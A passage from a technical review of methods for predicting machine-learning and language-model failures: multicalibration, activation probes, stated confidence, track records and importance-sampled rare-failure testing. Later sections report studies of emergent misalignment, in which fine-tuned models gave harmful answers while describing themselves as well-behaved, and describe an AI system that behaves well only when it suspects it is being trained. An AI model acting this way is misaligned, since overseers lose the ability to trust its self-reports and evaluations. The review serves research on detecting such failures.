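For group A this gives 0.9 + 0.32/(−0.8) = 0.5, and for group B, 0.9 + (−0.08)/(−0.8) = 1. The failure predictor's scores are enough to correct the main model without further training. The same is true of right-or-wrong marks, since flipping a yes-or-no answer that has a 70% chance of being wrong gives one that has a 70% chance of being right.

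The more possible answers there are, the less a flag helps to find the right one. If a flag marks the top answer of a thousand-class classifier as probably wrong, 999 others remain, and the developer still needs a label or a judge to find the right one. In such cases, targeted training has more to offer than direct correction.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that makes the direct correction on a large scale. A set of decision trees uses the input's features and the main model's prediction to adjust that prediction. Further rounds correct the adjusted predictions until the loss on held-out data stops falling. Across more than 120 production models, the correction improved cross-entropy loss for 88.7%. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling adjusts a prediction using only the prediction itself, so most of these models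 were making errors that a correction could find only by using the input's features.

The theory also suggests ranking candidate training data by the gap between the predicted loss and the self-estimate, rather than by the predicted loss alone. After the correction, group A still has an average loss of 0.25 and group B has none, so a developer who always trains on the inputs with the highest predicted loss would keep choosing A, although there is nothing left to learn there. A's gap is 0.32 before the correction and zero after it. Negative gaps count too, since group B's gap of −0.08 came from underconfidence, and correcting it provided a fifth of the total improvement.

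The advantage should therefore shrink as targeted training succeeds. Gollakota and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates fake data and a second is trained to tell the fakes from real data. The second network is useful during training, but by the end it should be unable to tell them apart. The developer has to fit a new failure predictor after each round to check whether the advantage has shrunk because training succeeded, since an old predictor can also lose its advantage by being out of date.

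Even when the second model no longer has an advantage, the remaining loss may still be reducible. In the example, 0.5 is the true probability for every input in group A. If half of A's inputs always had the label 1 and the other half always had 0, but neither model could tell the halves apart, all the numbers would be the same. One way to distinguish these cases is to collect several independent labels for the same input, as Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) do in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Two labels for an input in A would agree half the time if the outcome were a coin toss, and every time if a hidden rule determined it. In the second case, better features or a stronger main model could still reduce the loss.

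### The blind spot at one half

When p = 1/2, the squared loss is 1/4 whatever the label is. The self-estimate is also 1/4, so no failure predictor can improve on it, even if the main model is badly wrong. Suppose the model outputs 0.5 for every input, while half the inputs always have the label 1 and the rest always have 0. Correcting the outputs could reduce the loss to zero, but a failure predictor still has no advantage over the self-estimate. A milder version of the problem occurs when p is near 1/2. At p = 0.45, the factor 1 − 2p is only 0.1, so a large error in p hardly changes the average loss.

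Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions whose blind spots lie at different values of p. Replacing squared loss with a loss that penalises one kind of error more than the other would help, but replacing it with cross-entropy wouldn't, because squared loss and cross-entropy both treat the two labels alike and so have the same blind spot. Selecting the most uncertain inputs first is another safeguard, since these are the inputs with p near 1/2, which ranking by the gap between predicted loss and self-estimate would miss.

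### Tests of the theory

Gollakota and colleagues tested the correspondence on two public datasets, one about credit-card defaults and one about a bank's marketing calls. They trained six kinds of main model, from naive Bayes to a neural network, and four kinds of failure predictor that saw both the input features and p. They used features such as occupation, education and gender to define 13 subgroups in one dataset and 15 in the other, measured the calibration error in each subgroup, and took the largest as the multicalibration error.

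Failure predictors had a larger advantage when the main model had a larger multicalibration error. For the poorly calibrated models (decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes), the advantage was also larger in subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible, even within subgroups. This last result is discouraging for efforts to find a well-trained model's failures with a second model given the same features. However, the datasets were small and tabular, and Gollakota and colleagues did not retrain any main model on the flagged inputs, so the experiments test the equivalence but not its use in training.

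*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) extended the work to selective image classifiers, which answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. An ideal selective classifier would be more confident on every input it gets right than on any it gets wrong. The paper traces the shortfall from this ideal to five sources: noisy labels, a main model that is too weak, wrongly ordered confidence scores, small samples, and practical problems such as changed data. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't correct a wrong order. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that leaves the order almost unchanged, made the probabilities much more accurate but hardly reduced the shortfall. A deep ensemble, which averaged the outputs of five separately trained networks, reduced it the most.

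They then used a failure predictor to look for ordering errors. They trained a classifier on 80% of the training images. After each pass through the data, they used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its late-layer features. On CIFAR-10, the small network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence in predicting mistakes barely changed during training. On CIFAR-100, this advantage grew substantially for ordinary classifiers, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly changed for ensembles or for classifiers trained with a method that relabels uncertain images during training. On StanfordCars, which contains photographs of 196 kinds of car, the advantage grew even more for ordinary classifiers, and only the ensembles avoided the increase.

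The predictor's advantage can grow during training without contradicting the theory, because these classifiers were not learning from the predictor's flags. The predictor also had the marks on images that the classifier had never seen, which probably gave it information about errors on new images that the classifier's own training lacked. This result is more hopeful for targeted training than the one on tabular data, because it suggests that an ordinary image classifier can finish training with errors that its own features would help find.

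Rabanser and Papernot somewhat overstate their results by treating them as a measurement of ordering errors. They report only the change in advantage since the first pass, so a flat curve doesn't show that the advantage was zero. A second model can also gain an advantage just by rescaling the classifier's error estimates. If the classifier's stated chances of error are all half the true ones, a second model can beat it by doubling them, even if the classifier already ordered the inputs perfectly. Their proof that a small advantage guarantees a good ordering also omits a factor of 1/c, where c is the share of inputs the classifier answers, so the stated bound is unreliable for a classifier that answers few inputs.

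### Beyond fixed data and yes-or-no labels

The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't rule out large errors on a small group of inputs. Suppose the main model outputs 0.99 for one input in a thousand when the true rate there is 0.5. A predictor that identifies these inputs perfectly gains an advantage of only about 0.0002, even though the group's average loss is about 50 times the self-estimate. Finding small groups also takes a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on the number of examples needed grows 1,000-fold when the smallest group of interest is 100 times smaller.

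Gollakota and colleagues prove their results for two possible labels and expect many of them to extend to more. Extending them to open-ended text is harder, because a language model assigns probabilities to words, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated a model's own confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the largest group's share. This requires running the main model 50 times per input, which is the kind of computation a failure predictor is supposed to avoid.

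Measured this way, nearly all base language models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models trained further to follow instructions were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident. In one family of models, supervised training on example answers largely preserved calibration, but training on preferences between answers worsened it. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics problems. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on easy problems, where their most common answer was almost always right but often only modestly more frequent than the alternatives. A failure predictor may therefore have more room to improve on the self-estimates of chat and reasoning models than on those of base models.

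Conversations and sequences of actions need further definitions. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that most calibration work deals with single turns, and they define calibration at each turn given the conversation so far. An agent's early actions also determine its later inputs, whereas the theorem assumes that inputs and labels come from a fixed source.

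Even with yes-or-no labels, that source can change after training. If group A grew from 20% to 60% of the inputs, the uncorrected model's average loss would rise from 0.09 to 0.25 while its self-estimate stayed at 0.09. The corrected model would remain calibrated, since its output is right within each group. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves more generally that multicalibration can carry over to a new mix of inputs if the collection of groups is rich enough to describe the change. Multicalibration doesn't protect against a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If the true rate in group B fell from 1 to 0.7, the corrected model would be wrong about B, and so would a failure predictor fitted to the old data. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that when this relation varies, no single predictor can be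 best everywhere.

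## Predicting a language model's failures before it answers

Before a language model writes an answer, there are four ways to predict whether it will fail, and all of them take far less compute than sampling many answers to the same prompt.

| Source | What goes in | What training needs | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only classifier | The text of the prompt | Earlier prompts, with marks for the main model's answers | One pass through a small text model |
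| Activation probe | The main model's activations at the end of the prompt | The same marks, plus the activations | One pass of the main model over the prompt |
| Stated confidence | The prompt and a request for a confidence rating | Nothing | One pass over the prompt and a few words of output |
| Track record | Results on other questions, from the main model or from other models | Little or nothing | Almost nothing once the results exist |

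### P(IK), the early version

To train a model to estimate P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and turned every answer into a training example. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the label from the question. This predictor takes a lot of compute because it is a second model as large as the first.

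The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. A question counted as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
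| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Neither version trained on the word problems, so the rise from 0.624 to 0.752 suggests that more varied training data helps on unfamiliar tasks. The predictor also responded to information in the prompt, although it had trained only on questions without added text. P(IK) was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

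### Probes on the question

Later work left the main model unchanged and fitted a small probe to its activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. They ran a model on each question, saved the activations at the question's last token, and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The difference between the two averages is a direction w in activation space. A new question with activations h gets the score

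score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score predicts success.

They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and compared the probe with two alternatives. One was a prompt-only classifier fitted to embeddings, the lists of numbers a separate text model uses to represent each question's meaning. The other was each tested model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. They trained the probe and the classifier only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

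| Test questions | Prompt-only classifier | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (familiar) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The prompt-only classifier did slightly better on familiar questions, and the probe did better on most unfamiliar ones. On arithmetic, the classifier ranked questions worse than chance because its training on trivia was no use there. No method trained on trivia helped much with the word problems. A probe trained on word problems did reasonably well, so the activations contain relevant information, but in a different direction from the one that works for trivia.

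Fitting the probe takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. About 160 marked questions were enough to train a fairly robust probe, and a probe trained on 2,560 performed as well as one trained on 48,540. Most of the computation goes into running the main model to collect activations and answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 160 hours of GPU time for the whole study.

For *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, researchers at Oxford and University College London trained linear probes directly on mathematics problems and code. They compared the probes with a classifier based on the words in the prompt and with a prediction from prompt length alone. The results below are averages over three sets of mathematics problems. The Qwen models gave one answer to each problem, while for GPT-OSS-20B the researchers used the most common of five answers. GPT-OSS-20B can reason for a short,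 medium or long time before answering.

| Main model | Accuracy | Probe AUROC | Word-based AUROC | Length AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

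The probe on the model's activations usually predicted failures best, but for the weakest model, prompt length was a better predictor. On programming problems, the words of the prompt alone predicted failures well for the three weaker models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.81 to 0.91 for the probe.

The decline with longer reasoning would make failures harder to predict in most of today's models, which reason at length, but the exact figures are unreliable. One of the three problem sets, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, and GPT-OSS-20B failed just two of them at high reasoning, so a third of the 0.64 average depends on how the probe ranked two failures. A small nonlinear probe scored 0.76 in the same setting. Better evidence comes from a test on 2,975 school competition problems, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from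 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.40 at high, and the nonlinear probe did even worse. Activations from before the reasoning starts plausibly contain less information about the outcome of a long chain of reasoning than of a short one.

Even so, a system that used the probes to choose between cheap and expensive models matched the best model's 92% accuracy on one set of mathematics problems at about 70% lower cost.

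### Assessors that never run the main model

An assessor can be useful even without the main model's activations, which outsiders studying a commercial model usually can't access. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing assessors. It contains the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and of 38 of those models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Assessors train on the results from part of MMLU-Pro, then predict the results on the rest and on BIG-Bench Hard.

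PredictaBoard scores each assessor together with the model it assesses, because an assessor could be perfectly accurate about a model that always fails. The score is the share of prompts the pair can accept while keeping the error rate within a set limit. Suppose a model answers 75% of all prompts correctly, but its accuracy rises to 90% on the prompts its assessor rates safest, which make up 60% of the total. With an error limit of 10%, the pair scores 60%.

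Pacchiardi and colleagues tried four ways of turning prompts into numbers and three classifiers for each language model, which gave 492 pairs of model and predictor. Most performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The share of acceptable prompts fell sharply when the error limit tightened from 20% to 10%, and was near zero for limits below 5%. Results on BIG-Bench Hard were worse, and different pairs did best. The format may explain some of this, since a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question is scored the same as a known answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for that reason.

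A predictor with an AUROC of 0.7 makes a poor alarm but can still help a developer choose which prompts to sample. If the scores of failures and successes follow two bell curves of equal width, and failures are rare, the 5% of prompts ranked most likely to fail would contain about 18% of all failures, 3.7 times as many as a random 5%. PredictaBoard's acceptance measure doesn't capture this benefit because it is based on the prompts ranked safest, while a developer looking for training data wants the ones ranked most likely to fail.

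### Asking the model

Using a model's stated confidence requires no graded answers, but it was the weakest predictor on average in the comparison by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was no better than chance on four of the six datasets. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, it reached 0.91 on arithmetic and beat the model's probe, so the method may improve with better models. However, one large model is little evidence for a trend, and all six models tested are well behind current ones.

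Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking it for a number. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, told Llama 3 8B to answer in one word and measured how much probability it gave to its top choices for the first token. The instruction is meant to put the whole answer into that token, whereas a normal reply might begin with "The", whose probability doesn't show whether the model knows the fact. On short factual questions about topics missing from the training data, this measure had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, slightly above a probe's 0.70 to 0.73. It did worse than the probe on questions that need a long answer, because one word can't convey the whole answer.

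### Track records

The fourth source is a record of past results. In November 2026, Shan, Yang and Zhao tested how much of such a record a language model has already learned from public sources (*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*). They were competing in a contest to predict whether an AI system would answer each question of an unfamiliar benchmark correctly, given 0 to 31 of the system's graded answers. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions, and asked what share of the benchmark the system would get right.

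They moved Claude's estimate q a quarter of the way towards one half, giving m = 0.5 + 0.75(q − 0.5), and combined it with the graded answers as though it were worth four of them. After n answers, k of them right, the predicted accuracy is

(k + 4m) / (n + 4)

If Claude estimates 80%, m is 0.725. If the system then gets two of its first four questions right, the prediction falls to 4.9/8, or 61%.

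Claude's estimates explained 50% to 89% of the differences in accuracy between systems on seven benchmarks. Claude, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each picked the better of two systems 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a rule that picks the newer system. Almost all of Claude's advantage came from the system's name. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, it beat that rule by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

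However, someone choosing training data for one main model needs to know which questions it will fail, and Claude was much worse at predicting that. On four of five large benchmarks, all but one that tests fact recall, its ratings of question difficulty explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions, while its estimates of system accuracy explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems. In simulated contests, before the first graded answer, the difficulty ratings alone lowered the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.250 to 0.244, while the accuracy estimates alone lowered it to 0.221. Claude also can't draw on a model's public reputation if the model is still in training.

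Records of individual answers are more promising. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one predictor on the graded answers of eight language models, with each model's name in the prompt. It beat predictors trained on each model separately by an average of 0.041 AUROC. It also worked well on models it had never seen, though less well on new datasets. This suggests that a developer with few graded answers from a new model could add graded answers from older ones. These predictors also read the answers, however, so the gain may not be the same size when predicting failures in advance.

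### Does the predictor only learn which topics are hard?

Suppose a main model gets 90% of science questions right and 40% of history questions, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A predictor that flags every history question has an AUROC of 0.77, about as good as many published results, but it doesn't separate the history questions the model will fail from the ones it will get right.

Seo and colleagues tested how well such shortcuts predict Llama 3 8B's mistakes, using a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. The encoder can recognise a question's topic and format, but it is too small to hold many facts and has no access to Llama's activations. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. The researchers then split three of the datasets so that training and test questions came from different topics. In Mintaka they also removed questions with only two possible answers,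 which are easier to guess.

| Dataset | Encoder, same topics | Probe, same topics | Encoder, new topics | Probe, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka (short facts) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Much of the probe's apparent skill on ParaRel came from recognising topics. Its lead over the encoder there was only 0.06 when the topics were the same but 0.13 when they were new. On Explain, the lead shrank to 0.07.

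The probe's lead may arise because Llama, the main model, represents the questions better than a model with 22.7 million parameters does. The lead therefore does not establish Seo and colleagues' explanation, which is that Llama is aware of its own knowledge. A probe on another large model would be a fairer baseline. If that model's activations predict Llama's failures just as well, the first probe's signal is not specific to Llama.

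Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test with two models of the same size, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's averages were 0.41 and 0.48 on the same two sets. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. They also fine-tuned each model to predict its own results and the other's. Predictions of A's results scored 0.863 from either starting model, while predictions of B's scored 0.872 when they started from B and 0.846 when they started from A.

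Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain why the differences are so small. Models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so on an ordinary test another model's activations predict the main model's failures about as well as its own do. When they kept only questions on which the models disagreed, the main model's own activations were consistently better for factual questions but gave no advantage at any layer for mathematical reasoning. The advantage on factual questions makes sense if those failures depend on what a particular model has memorised, which another model's activations wouldn't show.

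Xiao and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of these questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have done at least as well. Since neither model beat that constant guess, the comparison is poor evidence about whether Llama has an advantage in predicting its own correctness.

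Human difficulty ratings can also help predict a model's failures. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes predicted how hard students found a problem more accurately than how often the model solved it. Even so, the probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more of the problems that people find hard, and the human ratings predicted its failures less reliably.

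A simple text classifier can find failures by recognising only which topics are hard for the main model. This becomes a problem after the first round of training. If the main model has improved on half of the history questions, the classifier will still flag all of them, and updating it with newly graded answers will only lower its failure score for history as a whole. To find the questions that still need work, a predictor has to distinguish between questions on the same topic. A developer can test this by measuring AUROC within each topic.

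### Is bad conduct as predictable as a wrong answer?

All these results concern wrong answers, but harmful answers may have a different cause. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. A probe trained to detect missing knowledge might help with mistakes, but it could easily miss cases where a model knows the right answer and gives a harmful one.

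In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other areas. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Each resulting model answered 350 questions on subjects such as discrimination and dangerous advice, and another language model rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Linear probes separated answers rated 3 or more from the rest with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on the model and layer. Probes trained on one of the six models also performed better than chance when applied to another. At first sight, these results suggest that harmful conduct is highly predictable.

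But these probes took as input the activations averaged over all the tokens of the answer, so they classified text the model had already written rather than predicting a failure in advance. A probe can score well on this task by recognising what harmful text looks like. The study also split its 350 questions at random into training and test sets, so similar questions could appear in both. It has no text-only baseline to show how much the probes gained from recognising the subject.

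Weckauff and colleagues ran one test before the models answered, asking each model to predict the harm rating its answer would receive. All the models predicted ratings that were too high for answers that turned out harmless and too low for answers that turned out harmful. This would happen if the models mostly guessed near the middle of the scale. The researchers report only the average errors, which don't show whether the models predicted higher ratings for the questions that led to more harmful answers. Letting the models see their answers first improved the ratings only modestly.

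More general self-reports were also unreliable, and a developer who relied on them would have missed three of the six misaligned models. The models were shown descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which they resembled. Those trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice nearly always chose the badly behaved one. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the well-behaved one every time, but when asked each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

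Activations from before the answer have had modest success in predicting another kind of behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will write a particular marker. The best probe, which read activations just before the model began to reason, had a median AUROC of 0.66 over four benchmarks, but its results on two of them were compatible with chance. The marker is not harmful, so this is only indirect evidence about bad conduct.

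Broadwater and Broadwater's prompt-only classifier is still the best direct evidence that harmful answers are predictable in advance. It did little better than a ranking by similarity to known failures, so the topic objection applies to it too. To test whether activations add anything, one could save them at the last token of each prompt, before the model answers, and train a probe on them. One could then compare that probe with a text classifier and with a probe on another model, using subjects that none of the three had trained on. Weckauff and colleagues' set-up would suit this test well, because the six models share a starting point and differ only in their fine-tuning. If two of them respond differently to the same question, its topic can't explain the difference.

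## Learning to predict failures that almost never happen

Most of the failure predictors described so far had at least roughly a hundred failures to learn from. A main model that fails once in 100,000 tries provides almost none, though a single failure may be a fatal crash. To predict failures this rare, a developer needs data from somewhere other than the main model's ordinary behaviour.

### Why random testing fails

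If an agent fails with a small probability p on each try, the chance of seeing no failures is about 37% after 1/p tries and about 5% after 3/p tries. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below ε therefore needs about 3/ε tries without a failure.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for whom one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and confirming that would take about 300 million test miles without a crash.

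Training a failure predictor takes even more tries, because it needs many failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing. The best versions typically fell in about one of every 110,000 episodes, where an episode is a single run from start to finish. Training took almost 300,000 episodes, and testing such an agent for the same number would produce only two or three falls.

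### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Agents fail more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on those failures. The predictor estimates

f*(x) = the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x

Here x is the part of the situation that the tester can choose. For the humanoid, x is the starting pose, and the agent fails if its head drops below a fixed height. In a second task, driving in a simulator, x is the shape of the track, and the agent fails if it hits a wall.

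Each training episode provides one example: the input x, the outcome, and a description θ of the agent at that moment. θ records how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore. Uesato and colleagues trained a small network with cross-entropy to predict the outcome from x and θ. To score an input for the finished agent, they set θ to its final value. They left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and 200,000 for the humanoid. The predictor required no extra runs because the agents already needed these episodes for training.

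A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose the true failure probability is a product of two factors:

f*(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

The first factor, g, is the difficulty of the input, and the second, h, is the weakness of the agent. If h is 0.1 for an early version and 0.0001 for the finished one, the early version provides 1,000 times as many failures per episode for learning g. The finished agent fails so rarely that the predictor may estimate its h badly, for example as 0.001. Every score for the finished agent is then ten times too high, so the predictor is poorly calibrated, but the inputs stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. Uesato and colleagues point out that neither finding failures nor estimating their rate depends on the overall scale of the scores, so only their relative sizes matter.

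### Finding a failure

Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of random inputs (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid), ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. Running the agent repeatedly on the single highest-scoring input would find a failure fastest if the predictor were perfect, but an imperfect predictor may have given that input a high score by mistake.

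They compared this search with random testing and with replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, most recent first. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find a failure, as the median and range over five agents.

| Task | Failure predictor | Replaying training failures | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | No failures found | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
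| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

For the humanoid, using the predictor cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying past failures took about 300 times as many episodes, so the predictor must have learned more than a list of them.

The humanoid predictor is excellent for choosing which poses to test, though it would make a poor alarm because only one in 33 of its top choices led to a fall. Picking the pose it rates most likely to cause a fall from 10,000 random ones is roughly the same as flagging the top 0.01%. Falls were about 3,100 times as common among these top poses as among random ones, so very roughly a third of all falls came from that 0.01%. Choosing from batches ten times as large made the search for falls about twice as fast again, so the predictor's errors were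 not yet the main obstacle.

### Estimating how often the agent fails

The agent fails more often on flagged inputs than on typical ones, so its failure rate on them overstates its overall rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is how often input x occurs naturally and Q(x) is how often the tester chooses it. A failure on a track that the tester chose 100 times more often than it naturally occurs counts as 1/100 of a failure. As long as Q gives some chance to every input on which the agent can fail, the weighted average is correct in expectation, and the choice of Q affects only how much the estimate varies.

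Uesato and colleagues proved that the variance is lowest when

Q(x) ∝ P(x) √f*(x)

Sampling in proportion to the square root of f* gives a lower-variance estimate than sampling in proportion to f* itself. Suppose that 1% of tracks are hard and cause a crash in 1% of runs, while the rest cause a crash in one run in a million. Sampling in proportion to f* would spend only 1% of the tests on the easy tracks, so a crash on one of them would count about 100 times, and the variance would be exactly the same as under random testing. With the square root, about half the tests go to each group, and the variance is 26 times lower.

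The tester draws a random input, keeps it with probability √f(x), where f is the learned predictor, and runs the agent only on the inputs kept. Each failure counts as 1/√f(x). The tester then rescales the result using the average of √f(x) over many random inputs, which takes little compute because it doesn't require running the agent. Multiplying f by a constant does not change the final result.

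This method needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These reductions of about 15-fold and 34-fold are much smaller than the gains in finding a failure. A good estimate has to cover every common kind of failure, whereas a search can stop after finding one. Targeted training probably needs similar coverage, because training mostly on one kind of failure may not fix the others.

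### Choosing an agent is not the same as improving it

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to look for the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at even intervals during training. After 500,000 test episodes, random testing had found no failures in 36 of the versions, so it could not rank those 36. Testing guided by the predictor selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select. Reliability went up and down during training, so the last version would not have been a safe default.

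The researchers suggest retraining agents on the failures they found, but they did not do so. Their results therefore show that the flags find failures, but not whether training on the flagged inputs helps. The closest evidence in the paper comes from how they trained the driving agent. Training it on harder tracks, with sharper turns than the test tracks, cut its failure rate roughly 20-fold. This shows that over-representing hard inputs can work, although people chose these inputs by hand.

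### When weak and strong agents fail differently

The method assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail on much the same inputs as the finished one, only more often. Suppose early versions crash mostly on sharp bends and, a hundred times less often, on one unusual double bend. If training fixes the sharp bends but not the double bend, nearly all the predictor's examples are of crashes that the finished agent no longer has. The predictor also receives θ, so it could learn that the places where the agent crashes change during training. But it would have to learn this from crashes on the double bend, which are rare in every version.

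The assumption seems to have held in both simulators. The risk estimates agreed with reference rates from 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes, which would be unlikely if the predictor had missed a large share of the failures. A real tester would have no reference rate, so if guided testing never found some kind of failure, the estimate would be too low and the tester wouldn't know. Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk by giving higher scores to unfamiliar humanoid poses. They also suggest running random testing alongside guided testing, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

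The assumption is less likely to hold under targeted training than under ordinary training, because targeted training aims to remove the failures that the predictor already recognises. The failures that remain are increasingly ones it never learned to recognise.

A strong model may also have abilities that its weaker versions lack. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) describes an AI system that avoids harmful behaviour whenever it suspects it is in training. Earlier versions that could not recognise training would provide no examples of this strategy, so a predictor fitted to their failures could easily miss it.

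There is moderate evidence that related language models have similar weaknesses. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared separate reinforcement learning runs that started from the same base model. The gains on individual problems in one run predicted the gains in another with a median correlation of 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for a second. The best signal from the base model itself reached only 0.36 and 0.17. Gains from another run are useful for targeted training because they help predict which problems training will fix, whereas a failure score shows only where the model fails. However, the method estimates success rates from a few dozen samples per problem, far too few to measure rare failures.

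Old failures can be a poor guide to a new model's overall behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Simulated conversations gave better forecasts than prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. One possible reason is that testing a new model on old failures can reveal which ones have been fixed but may miss new ones.

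### Rare inputs to language models

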